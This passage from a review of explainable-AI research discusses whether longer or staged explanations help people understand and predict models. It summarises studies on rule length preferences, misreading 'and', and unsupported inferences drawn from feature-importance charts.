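*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* provides more direct evidence on presenting information in stages. People who could expand a detailed explanation step by step took in much more content than people who saw a summary, but reported similar cognitive load. People who saw all the detail at once did not write consistently better critiques than people who saw a summary. However, the study measured the quality of critiques, and presenting detail in stages may help people less when they are predicting a model's behavior.

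### When people prefer longer explanations

People sometimes judge a longer explanation to be better, but it may not help them simulate a model more accurately. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call a model more *comprehensible* if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if they are more likely to accept it.

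Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare pairs of models. The students found larger models more understandable for labour contracts, but smaller ones more understandable for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson attributed the difference to the students knowing more about labour contracts, and suggested that extra steps and features may have helped people follow decisions about a familiar subject. This is reasonable, but two subjects are too few to confirm it, and the study recorded the students' opinions without testing whether they could apply the models.

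Experts can also find explanations too short. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, doctors rejected rules from a decision tree for this reason. They preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute and separated the evidence for a conclusion from the evidence against it.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility directly by showing people pairs of rules that reached the same kind of conclusion and covered similar numbers of cases. One rule might classify a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, and the other by its gills, stalk, ring and spores. Online workers made 1,002 judgments of 158 pairs. The researchers measured how preference related to length with Kendall's *τ*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people tend to prefer longer rules.

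| Subject | *τ* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Films | −0.01 | 0.837 |

People preferred longer rules in two of the four topics and showed no clear preference in the others. The mushroom result is less certain than its *p*-value suggests, because all 250 judgments were about the same ten pairs of rules.

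Some of the preference for longer rules may have come from misreading the word "and". In everyday speech, "friends and colleagues" can mean everyone in either group, but in a rule each condition must hold. When the researchers added screening questions about this, the preference disappeared for cities (*τ* = −0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (*τ* = 0.28). A reader who misreads "and" this way might find a long rule convincing because it seems to cover more cases, and would then apply it to cases it doesn't cover.

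People may also trust long rules that rest on little evidence. In another test, participants saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. They favoured rules that were right more often, but the number of films made no significant difference to their choices. Adding conditions to a rule often makes it more accurate on the training data but reduces the number of cases it covers, so a longer rule can look more convincing even though less evidence supports it.

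People's preference for more detail also has limits, since most of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants chose explanations with 16 concepts or fewer.

### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

A short explanation can be accurate and still mislead people about what it omits. Even in the music study, where a sheet listed every feature the system used, all 17 participants at some point assumed that it used other information. One asked whether it used lyrics.

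Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this tendency on 200 people. Participants saw four explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model
- a map of how the prediction changed with two of the features
- a sentence describing a change that would alter the prediction
- the model itself, either a decision tree or a logistic regression

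For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart could show that glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk.

People were better at using the information in the bar chart and the map than in the other two explanations, but they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation didn't contain the answer. This kind of mistake could make simulation less accurate, because someone who wrongly assumes that a feature raises the risk will mispredict the model's output whenever that feature matters, and may have no reason to check.

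The format of the questions may partly explain the trade-off. "Cannot infer" was always the correct answer for unsupported statements and never for the others. People who were confused by an explanation might choose "cannot infer" for both kinds of statement, and so appear to understand the explanation's limits. Each explanation also had its own statements, some of which may have been harder than others.

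The single sentence was one of the shortest explanations in the study, yet people drew fewer unsupported conclusions from it than from the bar chart or the map, so the study doesn't show that shortening an explanation makes it misleading. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly or adding another explanation that supplies the missing information. For the bar chart, a note that the bars don't show the direction of each feature's effect would take only one line.
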